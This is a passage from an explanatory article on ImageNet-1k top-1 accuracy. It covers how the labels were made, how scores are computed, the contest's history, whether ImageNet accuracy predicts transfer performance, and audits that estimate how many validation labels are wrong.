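# ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy as a benchmark: saturation, label errors and conflicting leaderboard scores

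## What does ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy measure?

ImageNet-1k is a collection of about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "whippet" and "cash machine". Computer vision researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that assign a class to a photograph. They usually compare classifiers by top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which a model's highest-ranked class matches the photograph's label. A model with a top-1 accuracy of 80% has matched the label on 40,000 of the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use for the test. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) still calls top-1 accuracy the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

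The labels, which came from a particular process, determine whether a match between the model's top prediction and the label means that the model has recognised what is in the picture.

### How the photographs got their labels

ImageNet-1k is a subset of ImageNet, a larger database that held 3.2 million images in 5,247 classes when Deng et al. introduced it in *ImageNet* (2009). Each class is a set of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English that arranges these sets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog".

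The creators then searched for images of each class by entering its synonyms into several image search engines. They also ran queries that added words from the parent class, and some queries in other languages. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "whippet", which was also searched as "whippet dog". Each image's proposed label was the class whose search had returned it.

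Most search results were unusable, so the creators hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to sift them. More than 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the process to build a new test set. A worker saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of 48 candidate images, and selected every image that contained an object of that class. The instructions were to ignore other objects and clutter in the scene. Several workers saw each grid, and an image entered the dataset if enough of them selected it. The level of agreement required varied by class.

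Workers never chose between classes or saw the names of the other classes. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who saw a Norwich terrier in a grid headed "Norfolk terrier" would probably have clicked on it. The check was therefore unlikely to catch images where the search engine had returned the wrong breed.

Each photograph has exactly one label because the query supplied one class and the workers could only accept or reject it. Volkov and colleagues show a photograph labelled "computer mouse" in which they found seven further ImageNet classes, including a desk, a computer keyboard, a cellular telephone and a window shade. The label is correct but incomplete. If the same photograph had turned up in a search for "desk", its label would presumably be "desk".

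Many ImageNet images have more than one correct answer among the 1,000 classes. Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 of the test photographs, ten per class, and gathered possible labels for each from the predictions of ten models. They then had workers mark every distinct object and name the main one. In 2,156 of the photographs, the workers found objects from at least two classes, and in 650 of those, the majority chose something other than the stored label as the main object. This happened with photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a distinctive spiked German helmet, where the military uniform beneath it often takes up more of the picture. Models still tend to answer "pickelhaube" on these images. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the models have learned that uniforms often appear in photographs labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhaubes rarely appear in photographs labelled "military uniform".

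Tsipras and colleagues also repeated the original yes-or-no question with workers, this time for classes other than the original label. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other class at least as often as the original label. This figure may be a little high. Images got into ImageNet by collecting enough votes, and some of those votes were luck, so the original label will tend to get fewer votes in a second count. The researchers consider this bias negligible because the result held when they varied the number of workers. When workers had to choose among all the candidate labels at once, they picked substantially fewer labels, so part of the ambiguity comes from the form of the question and would not go away with more careful workers.

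Recht and colleagues found the same unevenness in 2018 when they included original test photographs in their own grids. On average, 71% of workers selected a photograph as showing its class. The share ranged from 80% to 100% for "African elephant". It was much lower for "nail", the metal fastener, because workers often thought the word meant fingernails.

An image's original label is the class whose search returned the photograph, provided crowd workers agreed that the class appears somewhere in it. The label usually matches what a person would say the picture shows, but about 12% of labels are wrong by Volkov and colleagues' count.

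### Which images count towards the score

The thousand classes date from a yearly contest that the ImageNet team began in 2010, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Olga Russakovsky, Jia Deng and colleagues describe the making of its data in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The 2012 edition of the classification data is what researchers now call ImageNet-1k. Why the team settled on these particular classes is not entirely clear, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks, and the selection is lopsided. In the class list that Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* reproduces, 118 consecutive entries, from "Chihuahua" to "Mexican hairless", are breeds of dog. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts datasets and models.)

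The full ImageNet is larger, with more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. Researchers often call it ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k. It exists in several versions. Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets* lists one, Winter21, that has 19,127 classes and no split into training and test images. "Trained on ImageNet" normally means the thousand-class set, so a results table that lists only "ImageNet" can hide the fact that a model was trained on the full database, which has roughly eleven times as many images.

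ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs, according to ImageNet's download page. The training set has between 732 and 1,300 photographs per class, while the validation set has exactly 50. Each class therefore accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the validation score, and each photograph for 0.002 points. The dog breeds together account for 11.8 of the 100 points.

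Machine-learning researchers normally use a validation set to make choices, such as how long to train or which of two designs to keep, and a separate test set for one final measurement. With ImageNet-1k, they mostly use the validation set for both. The ImageNet team never released the labels of the 100,000 test images, so that nobody could tune a model to them. To get a test score, a team has to register for an account and upload a file with five ranked guesses for each image, and ImageNet asks for no more than two submissions a week. The validation labels are public, so anyone can compute a validation score in minutes, as often as they like.

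So most publications report the validation score, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that people use the validation set as a test set. Almost every "ImageNet accuracy" in a paper or on a leaderboard was measured on these 50,000 photographs. The drawback is that researchers often choose their settings using the same images on which they later report a result.

The three parts are also not random samples from one pool. Recht and colleagues point out that the training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Even a model that nobody has tuned on the validation set is therefore tested on a slightly different mix of photographs from the one it was trained on.

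### Top-1 and top-5

A classifier gives each image *x* a score *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) for each class *c*. Write *y<sub>i</sub>* for the original label of image *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *T*₅(*x<sub>i</sub>*) for the five classes with the highest scores. With *N* images,

$$\text{top-1 accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{c} f_c(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

$$\text{top-5 accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i\in T_5(x_i)\right]$$

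The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, and *N* is 50,000 for the validation set. Error is one minus accuracy. Random guessing would give 0.1% top-1 accuracy and 0.5% top-5 accuracy.

Take three invented photographs:

| Original label | The model's five highest-ranked classes, in order | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whippet | whippet, Italian greyhound, Saluki, borzoi, basenji | match | match |
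| computer mouse | computer keyboard, computer mouse, desk, space bar, cellular telephone | miss | match |
| Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier, cairn, Border terrier, Australian terrier, Irish terrier | miss | miss |

Top-1 accuracy is one in three and top-5 accuracy is two in three. If the second photograph does show a keyboard beside the mouse, the model has made no mistake that a person would recognise, yet top-1 accuracy counts an error. The contest's organisers adopted the top-5 measure largely because of such images. Tsipras and colleagues note that top-5 works less well for photographs of a single object, because a model can list four wrong classes and still get full credit. A classifier that could not tell a whippet from four similar hounds would do well on top-5 and badly on top-1.

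### From image file to score

Photographs in ImageNet come in many sizes, and most networks expect one. Every step between the stored file and the final figure belongs to the evaluation pipeline. PyTorch's *resnet50* page, part of the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, sets out a typical one for ResNet-50, a network with about 25.6 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts):

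1. Resize the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels long.
2. Cut a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the centre.
3. Rescale the colour values to lie between 0 and 1, then normalise them: subtract a fixed mean from each of the red, green and blue channels and divide by a fixed standard deviation.
4. Run the network, which returns 1,000 scores, and take the class with the highest one as the prediction.

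A typical ImageNet photograph measures around 500 by 400 pixels. Resizing reduces it to 320 by 256, and the centre crop keeps only 61% of that area. The crop can remove an object near the edge, which is one reason the choice of resizing and cropping can change a score.

With this pipeline, PyTorch lists a top-1 accuracy of 76.13% (38,065 photographs) and a top-5 accuracy of 92.862% (46,431 photographs). The difference is the 8,366 photographs for which the model ranked the original label second to fifth.

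The same page offers another set of weights for the same network, equal in number but trained with a newer recipe. These weights come with a resize to 232 pixels instead of 256, and they reach 80.858% top-1 and 95.434% top-5. "ResNet-50" can therefore refer to two top-1 scores almost five points apart. A particular set of trained weights is called a checkpoint, and accuracy depends on the checkpoint and the pipeline it is run through, not only on the architecture.

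### What the model learned from beforehand

Both of these checkpoints learned from the ImageNet-1k training images and their labels, starting from random weights. Many models reach the test by other routes, and tables of results often list them all in one column. Five terms cover most cases:

- Pretraining is a first round of training on other, usually larger data, such as the full ImageNet or captioned images from the web.
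- Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on the ImageNet-1k training set, usually adjusting all its weights.
- A linear probe leaves the pretrained network as it is and trains a single new layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into 1,000 class scores.
- *k*-nearest-neighbour classification trains no new weights: it finds the *k* training images whose internal descriptions lie closest to that of the test image and lets their labels vote.
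- Zero-shot classification uses no ImageNet labels: a model trained on images paired with text compares the photograph with the 1,000 class names and picks the closest.

A linear probe or nearest-neighbour score indicates how well the pretrained network already separates the classes, while a fine-tuning score shows how accurate the whole network can become once it adapts to the task. In ResNet-50, a linear probe would train only the final layer, which holds about 2 million of the 25.6 million weights.

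The routes also differ in how much a model can learn about the dataset's labeling conventions. A fine-tuned network can learn from more than a million examples that a man in a spiked helmet counts as "pickelhaube" and not as "military uniform". A zero-shot model has to rely on the class names, which can be misleading. For example, in ImageNet-1k a "kite" is a bird of prey and an "admiral" is a butterfly.

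## Why did it become the standard measure of vision models?

ImageNet became the standard test for image classifiers through the yearly contest that its creators ran from 2010 to 2017. The contest's official measure was top-5 error on the hidden test images, but researchers later adopted top-1 accuracy on the validation set as the standard measure in their papers.

### The contest

The organisers took their format from PASCAL VOC, an object recognition contest that began in 2005. In 2010 PASCAL VOC had 20 classes and 19,737 images, while the first ImageNet contest had 1,000 classes and about 1.46 million. Once the organisers had released each year's images, teams had about four months to upload their guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* lists the results up to 2014. These are the two best teams of each year among those that used only the training images provided:

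| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | XRCE | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | UvA | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | ISI | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | NUS | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | VGG | 7.3% |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed rules to compute descriptions of each image, such as the directions of its edges, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on those descriptions. SuperVision was a team of three from the University of Toronto, and its network is now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which had 60 million weights and learned its own description from the pixels. It was a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image and feeds the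 results to further layers of filters. Graphics cards made for video games were powerful enough to train it in under a week.

AlexNet's margin of victory is often given as 10.8 percentage points, but that figure compares entries trained on different data. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, used only the contest's own training images and had an error rate of 26.17%. The AlexNet entry that reached 15.32% also used images from the full ImageNet. With only the contest's images, AlexNet's error rate was 16.42%, a lead of 9.75 points, or about 9,750 of the 100,000 test photographs. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. The organisers rescored each entry on many random resamples of the test images, and 99.9% of AlexNet's results fell between 16.04% and 16.80%. The result was also hard to attribute to a favourable choice of test, because every team was scored on the same images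 and only the organisers had the test labels.

Other teams switched to deep convolutional networks within a year. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. In 2014 there were 36 teams, and all the top ones used them. This rapid switch gave the contest, and then its dataset, a reputation for detecting real advances.

The organisers also provided a human score for comparison. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with up to five guesses each. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0% on 258 images, and nearly half of those errors occurred because the annotator didn't realise the right class was an option. When the 2015 winner reached 3.57%, people widely described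 it as better than human, though the human figure was essentially one person's score.

By 2017, 29 of the 38 competing teams had a top-5 accuracy above 95%, and the organisers ended the contest.

### From top-5 to top-1

In the first two years, the organisers computed top-5 error, top-1 error and a hierarchical error, which penalised a model less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5, which they considered the simplest and the best suited to images with a single label.

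Researchers continued to report both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test vision systems, credits the contest with popularising the two measures together. For some years, top-5 was the main measure. *Ristretto* (2016), a paper on making networks run with fewer resources, reports that most researchers preferred it because even people struggle to tell some of the classes apart.

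The move to the validation set had begun earlier. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper behind the VGG entry in the table above, used the validation set as its test set for most experiments. The team sent only some of its results to the official server. The validation set was more convenient because designing a network means comparing dozens of variants, and the server's limit of two submissions a week (which one team broke in 2015) was too low for that.

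Top-1 most likely replaced top-5 because top-5 scores had become too similar to tell good models apart. No rule or announcement made the change. The winning top-5 error in 2017 was about 2.3%. Top-1 accuracy still showed larger differences. For example, the two sets of ResNet-50 weights that PyTorch offers differ by 4.7 points in top-1 accuracy but only 2.6 in top-5. The contest, which was the only institution that had required top-5, also ended. The switch to top-1 brought back the problem of photographs with several objects, which the organisers had adopted top-5 to ease.

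### Why researchers kept it

Volkov and colleagues find ImageNet-1k results in virtually every recent paper that proposes a new vision architecture, even though the benchmark's contest has closed. One reason is that the thousand classes and their images have stayed the same since 2012. The organisers had replaced 321 classes in 2011, dropping some such as "New Zealand beach" because nobody could draw a box around the object, and another 90 in 2012 to make room for dog breeds. Because the data is now fixed, a researcher can compare a new network's score with more than a decade of earlier scores without rerunning the old models, although differences in training data and in the evaluation pipeline make many of those comparisons less exact than they look.

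The long record of scores also discourages correcting the labels. Scores on corrected labels are not comparable with the old ones, as Volkov and colleagues warn about their own relabelling, which accepts any of several correct answers. A team that reports only the corrected score cannot compare its model with earlier work, so most teams still report the original score.

Researchers also reused networks trained on ImageNet for other tasks, which is called transfer learning. Someone with 2,000 labelled photographs of flowers has too few to train a large network well from random weights, but can start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) found that a network starting from ImageNet weights needed 1,151 training steps on average to get within a set distance of its best result on a new dataset, compared with 19,531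 when starting from random weights. On half of the 12 datasets they tried, fine-tuning a good ImageNet network matched or beat the best published result.

Networks trained on ImageNet also became the starting point for systems that locate or outline objects. Laboratories therefore trained on ImageNet regardless of what they planned to do next, and got the score with almost no extra work. Anyone choosing among the published networks needed a way to rank them, and the ImageNet score was printed beside each one.

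### Does a better ImageNet model do better elsewhere?

Ranking networks this way makes sense only if a higher ImageNet score means better results on other tasks. Researchers had long assumed so, and Kornblith and colleagues were the first to test it systematically. They took 16 convolutional networks with top-1 accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% and tested them on 12 datasets, including food, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and indoor and outdoor scenes. For each network, they trained a linear probe with the ImageNet weights frozen, fine-tuned the network, and trained the same architecture from random weights.

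To compare easy and hard datasets they converted each accuracy *p* to log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a step from 98% to 99% counts far more than one from 50% to 51%, because it halves the errors. They then averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets and correlated the averages with ImageNet accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 would mean there is no linear relation.

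| How the network was used | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen ImageNet weights, new classifier | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned from ImageNet weights | 0.96 |
| Trained from random weights | 0.55 |

The first two figures are very high, and they are the best scientific argument for the measure. But they are averages over 12 datasets, so they conceal much of the variation that someone with a single task would see. The third figure varied with dataset size. The correlation was 0.29 and not statistically significant on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, and 0.86 on the larger ones.

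A more serious qualification is that the correlation for frozen networks depended on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used checkpoints published by other teams instead, the correlation for frozen weights was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices common in one family of networks. One was label smoothing, which trains the network to put slightly less than full confidence in the label and spread the rest over the other classes. Another was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Together, the four choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they changed the average result on other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks.

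Fine-tuning made the networks much less sensitive to these settings, presumably because it lets their internal features change. Leaderboards rank published checkpoints, which each team trained in its own way, so a half-point lead is weak evidence that a network will be better for someone who plans to use it frozen.

Kornblith and colleagues concluded that the field had not, in a broad sense, tailored its networks to ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) doubted that the 12 datasets could show this, because all 12 had come from the web, often from the same search engines and the same Flickr site as ImageNet. They chose six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose, and on each they fine-tuned 19 networks, ranging from AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet) to recent networks (83.4%).

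Across all 19 networks, better ImageNet models did tend to do better. Much of that trend depended on the oldest and weakest networks. Among those above 70% on ImageNet, Fang and colleagues found the following, with every task's own measure put on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
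| Eye disease in photographs of the retina | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Correlations shrink when the models compared are similar, but this cannot fully explain the weaker correlation, because the networks in the earlier study covered an equally narrow range. Fang and colleagues used their own procedure to repeat the earlier test on CIFAR-10, one of that study's web datasets, and again found a strong correlation. The number of classes, the amount of training data and the size of the networks did not explain the difference either.

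Another possible explanation is that the tasks were too easy. This fits the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet was at least 98.5% accurate, but not the retina photographs. Scores on the retina task could still improve, but a better ImageNet architecture did not raise them. The score measures agreement with doctors' grades of severity, with 1 as perfect agreement. A ResNet-50 with larger images, more varied training images and extra data scored 0.896. The deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890 with the same additions, and the winner of a public competition on this task scored 0.936.

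Fang and colleagues favour an explanation based on where the images came from. A network that does well on one collection of web photographs will probably do well on another, but images of retinas and microscope slides look different from web photographs. The paper's results do not fit this perfectly, since better ImageNet networks brought the largest gains on the microscope images and almost none on the cassava leaves, which are ordinary photographs of plants. The researchers also found that the practical tasks have something in common that ImageNet accuracy does not measure. On every task except the satellite images, a network's average score on the other five helped predict its score even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy.

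Both studies mainly examined networks trained on ImageNet's own labels. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, also included models trained with CLIP, a method that learns to match images with their captions. They compared four models of similar size. Two were trained on labels from the full ImageNet and then from ImageNet-1k, and the other two on 400 million captioned web images. Each pair had a ConvNeXt, which is a modern convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. They tested transfer with a linear probe on each of the 19 varied datasets in the VTAB collection.

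| Model | ImageNet-1k top-1 | Average on VTAB |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| ConvNeXt, trained on labels | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 66.3% | 72.2% |

The CLIP models score more than 18 points lower on ImageNet and still transfer best. This does not by itself refute the ImageNet ranking, because the CLIP scores are zero-shot, while the other two models were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Part of the gap therefore reflects training on its labels. The first two rows make a fairer comparison, since both models were fine-tuned and have the same ImageNet score, yet they differ by 3.2 points on VTAB. Vishniakov and colleagues could not estimate a correlation from only four models, but they do show that models with equal ImageNet scores can differ in ways that matter to a user.

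All of this work predates the current generation of pretrained vision models, such as Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's DINOv3, both from 2025. SigLIP 2 learns from images and text, as CLIP does, so comparing its zero-shot score with a fine-tuned model's score requires the same caution. DINOv3 learns from images without labels or captions. Vishniakov and colleagues excluded models of that kind because they behaved much like models trained on labels in early trials, possibly because they had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. People often use DINOv3 frozen, without fine-tuning, so this finding and the correlation of 0.99 among older convolutional networks may not hold for it.

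## How many of the labels are wrong, and in what ways?

About 12% of the validation labels are wrong, according to the most thorough relabelling so far, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026. Other audits found error rates from about 6% to 20%, but they covered different photographs and used different rules for what counts as an error. Even people who check the same photographs often disagree. ImageNet also has other faults, such as pairs of classes that mean the same thing.

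### Wrong labels and missing classes

In the simplest case, the labelled object is not in the photograph. One validation photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Other errors are hard to see without expertise. A photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks almost the same but has its own class. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this with a reverse image search that traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

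Some classes are mostly mislabelled because their names have a second meaning. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" is also a word for a young fox of any species. Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, found that 92% of the validation photographs labelled "kit fox" show young foxes of other species. In the class "leaf beetle", 52% of the photographs are mislabelled, and most of those show other beetles sitting on leaves, many of them ladybugs, which have their own class.

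For some photographs, none of the 1,000 classes is right. The classes for weasels and their relatives include photographs of voles and tayras, and ImageNet has no class for either animal. A model is marked correct on such a photograph only if it predicts the same wrong class as the label.

### Overlapping classes

Even a photograph of a single object can have several right answers, because some of the classes overlap.

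"Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, although most people now use the words interchangeably. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the training photographs of both. It classified 36% of the photographs labelled "laptop" as laptops and 45% as notebooks. "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" are also separate classes. In WordNet, a sunglass is a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but the photographs in both classes show sunglasses.

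In other cases, one class contains another. Every agaric is a mushroom and every meerkat is a mongoose, and all four are classes. A "tusker" is an elephant with long tusks, so most tuskers are also African elephants. The contest's organisers tried to prevent this by choosing no class that was above another in the hierarchy, but the hierarchy evidently omits some of these relations. Some classes are parts of objects in other classes. Most computer keyboards have a space bar, and nearly every sports car has a car wheel.

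To find out how common these problems are, Kisel and colleagues took the classes on which a strong classifier made many errors, clustered them and reviewed the clusters by hand. They identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. OpenCLIP's validation accuracy was 73.5% on these classes and 86.6% on the others. Part of that gap comes from selecting classes with high error rates.

### Mismatched and duplicate photographs

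The training and validation photographs of a class can show different things. The training photographs labelled "canoe" mostly show canoes, but all 50 validation photographs show kayaks, which have no class of their own. Those 50 labels are wrong unless a kayak counts as a canoe. In the class "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires. Their labels are correct, but the class mostly tests whether a model recognises that building.

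Duplicates are another problem. Kisel and colleagues used a neural network to find photographs that looked alike and then compared them pixel by pixel. They found exact copies of 797 validation photographs in the training set, which matches the count in Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues' *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). In every case, the two copies have different labels. Another 29 pairs of identical photographs within the validation set also have different labels. ImageNet's creators had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not across classes.

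If two identical photographs have different labels, either both labels are valid or at least one is wrong. A model that has memorised the training copy's label will probably be marked wrong on the validation copy. Another 269 validation photographs have near-duplicates in the training set, such as a second picture from a slightly different angle. Most of these pairs share a label, so they could make the test slightly easier.

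### Checking the most suspicious labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors without having people check all 50,000 photographs. They first used an algorithm called confident learning to select the labels most likely to be wrong. It starts from the probabilities that a trained network, here a ResNet-50, assigns to each class for each photograph. From these it estimates how often photographs that truly belong to one class carry the label of another. If *ỹ* is the given label and *y*\* the true one, the estimated share of wrong labels is

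$$\hat\rho = 1-\sum_{i}\hat p(\tilde y=i,\;y^{*}=i)$$

The algorithm then calculates a margin for each photograph *x* with label *i*:

$$\hat p(\tilde y=i;x)-\max_{j\neq i}\hat p(\tilde y=j;x)$$

The margin is negative when the network assigns a higher probability to some other class than to the label. The algorithm flags the *ρ̂n* photographs with the lowest margins, where *n* is the total number of photographs. It flagged 5,440 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, or 10.9%.

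Five workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged photograph. They saw examples of the labelled class and of the class the network preferred, and they said whether the photograph showed the first, the second, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. That gave 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set:

| What most of the five workers saw | Photographs |
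|---|---|
| Only the class the network preferred | 1,428 |
| Both classes | 597 |
| Neither class | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

In the 597 photographs with both classes, the original label is incomplete but correct. Without them, the count falls to 2,319, or 4.6%.

Northcutt and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds because they assumed that every label the algorithm had not flagged was right. Volkov and colleagues later found 6,036 wrong labels, more than the number of photographs the algorithm had flagged, so it probably missed many errors. One likely reason is that the network was trained on labels with the same faults. A network trained on hundreds of domestic ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" will probably predict that label for another one, so the algorithm would not flag the error. The workers who checked the flagged photographs could also miss errors, because they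 were not experts.

The algorithm also flags some correct labels, especially on images with unusual views. Examples from the ten datasets the researchers checked include a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a runway seen from a cockpit. The workers rejected these flags and nearly half of the others on ImageNet labels.

### Choosing among suggested classes

An audit that checks only the original label and one alternative can miss other valid classes. Several teams therefore gave people a longer list of classes, drawn from the predictions of several models.

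Tsipras and colleagues had workers choose the main object in 10,000 validation photographs, and their choice matched the original label on only about 80% of them. The mismatches include photographs where the labelled object is present but something else is more prominent. Workers also had to choose one class for each object even if they were unsure, so a worker who guessed wrongly between "Staffordshire bull terrier" and "American Staffordshire terrier" would disagree with a correct label. The result therefore doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, although it is one source of the claim that 20% of ImageNet's labels are.

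Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), producing the "reassessed labels", or ReaL. They began with 19 models, which together suggested an average of 13 classes per photograph. To shorten the list, they had five computer vision experts label 256 photographs, then looked for a smaller group of models that still suggested nearly all of the experts' labels. Six models covered 97.1% of those labels, with an average of 7.4 suggestions per photograph.

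All six models agreed with the original label on 25,111 photographs, and the researchers kept those labels without human review. Five crowd workers examined each of the other 24,889. For every suggested class, they answered "yes" or "no" if they were at least 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers combined the answers with a statistical method that gave less weight to workers who seemed to make more errors. For animals, they also counted the original label as a sixth worker's vote, because non-experts often can't identify the species.

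The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The remaining 3,163 photographs got no label. Volkov and colleagues count another 4,531 photographs whose original label is not among the accepted ones. Together, the two groups make 7,694 rejected labels, or 15.4%.

This method misses errors in the half of the photographs that nobody checked, where all six models may have learned the same mistake. It also rejects some correct labels, since a photograph could end up without a label because the workers were unsure. Beyer and colleagues concluded that for classes that are hard to tell apart, their labels were about as good as the originals.

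In a 2020 project, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues used experts instead of crowd workers. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, three experts reviewed the predictions of 70 models on 20,000 validation photographs. The experts rejected far fewer of the original labels, 4.5% by Volkov and colleagues' count, probably in part because trained reviewers are less likely than crowd workers to reject a correct dog breed.

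But the list of suggestions was still incomplete. Vasudevan and colleagues examined 676 photographs that a newer model had got wrong according to these labels. In 221 of them, the experts had never reviewed the newer model's answer, because none of the 70 models had given it. A panel of five reviewers decided that in 140 of those cases, the new answer was right or the accepted label was wrong.

### Asking wildlife experts

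Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 specialists, such as primate biologists, to check the 269 classes of wild animals, which have 13,450 validation photographs, 27% of the total. The specialists saw each photograph with its label and said whether the label was right. The majority decided, and a label with a tied vote counted as correct.

They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half of the labels were wrong. Classes that name a single species had a higher error rate (15.5%) than broader ones such as "scorpion" (9.2%), as one would expect if the original workers recognised the kind of animal but not the species.

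Experts can catch errors that crowd workers miss, but they also tend to apply scientific definitions. They rejected 90% of the photographs labelled "goldfinch", mostly because these show the American goldfinch and the class is defined by the Latin name of a different species. Many Americans would call those labels correct. The rule for ties, however, lowers the number of labels counted as wrong. Only two specialists checked the fish, for example, so a label counted as wrong only if both rejected it.

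The class "black-footed ferret" is an extreme case. The animal is rare and nocturnal, and Luccioni and Rolnick found that 98% of the labels in this class were wrong. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the same class and three related ones, and got the same result:

| Class | Labels the expert confirmed |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

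The expert could not confirm some labels because the photograph was too unclear to identify the animal. This was true of 30% of the photographs in the mink class, where hardly any labels were definitely wrong. In the black-footed ferret class, however, 80% of the photographs show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own.

### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues, many of whom had also worked on *Flaws of ImageNet*, expected their earlier analysis to let them write reliable instructions in advance, but they had to revise them repeatedly during the work. They call the resulting labels ReImageNet.

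The researchers trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50. None specialised in the subjects of the classes, although some knew a lot about dogs or cars. Each annotator practised on difficult classes and began the actual labelling only after the researchers had approved the results. Later, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same photographs, without telling them, to check whether they agreed.

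The annotators worked on one group of similar classes at a time. The researchers based the 97 groups on WordNet and then corrected them by hand. Half of the groups had seven classes or fewer, and the largest, birds, had 59. An annotator working on terriers could therefore compare the breeds, which the original workers could not do.

Before labelling a group, annotators looked through its photographs, consulted sources such as iNaturalist (a website with expert-verified wildlife photographs) and wrote a definition of each class based on its photographs. For instance, the class "ear" refers to the grain-bearing spike of a cereal plant, but nearly all of its photographs show corn. When a class name was misleading, the team preferred to change the name rather than discard the photographs.

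The annotators then drew a box around each object and chose its class. The software suggested up to five boxes from an object detector and OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes, with example photographs of each class. Annotators could ignore these suggestions, mark an object as "not sure", or record that the photograph showed none of the 1,000 classes.

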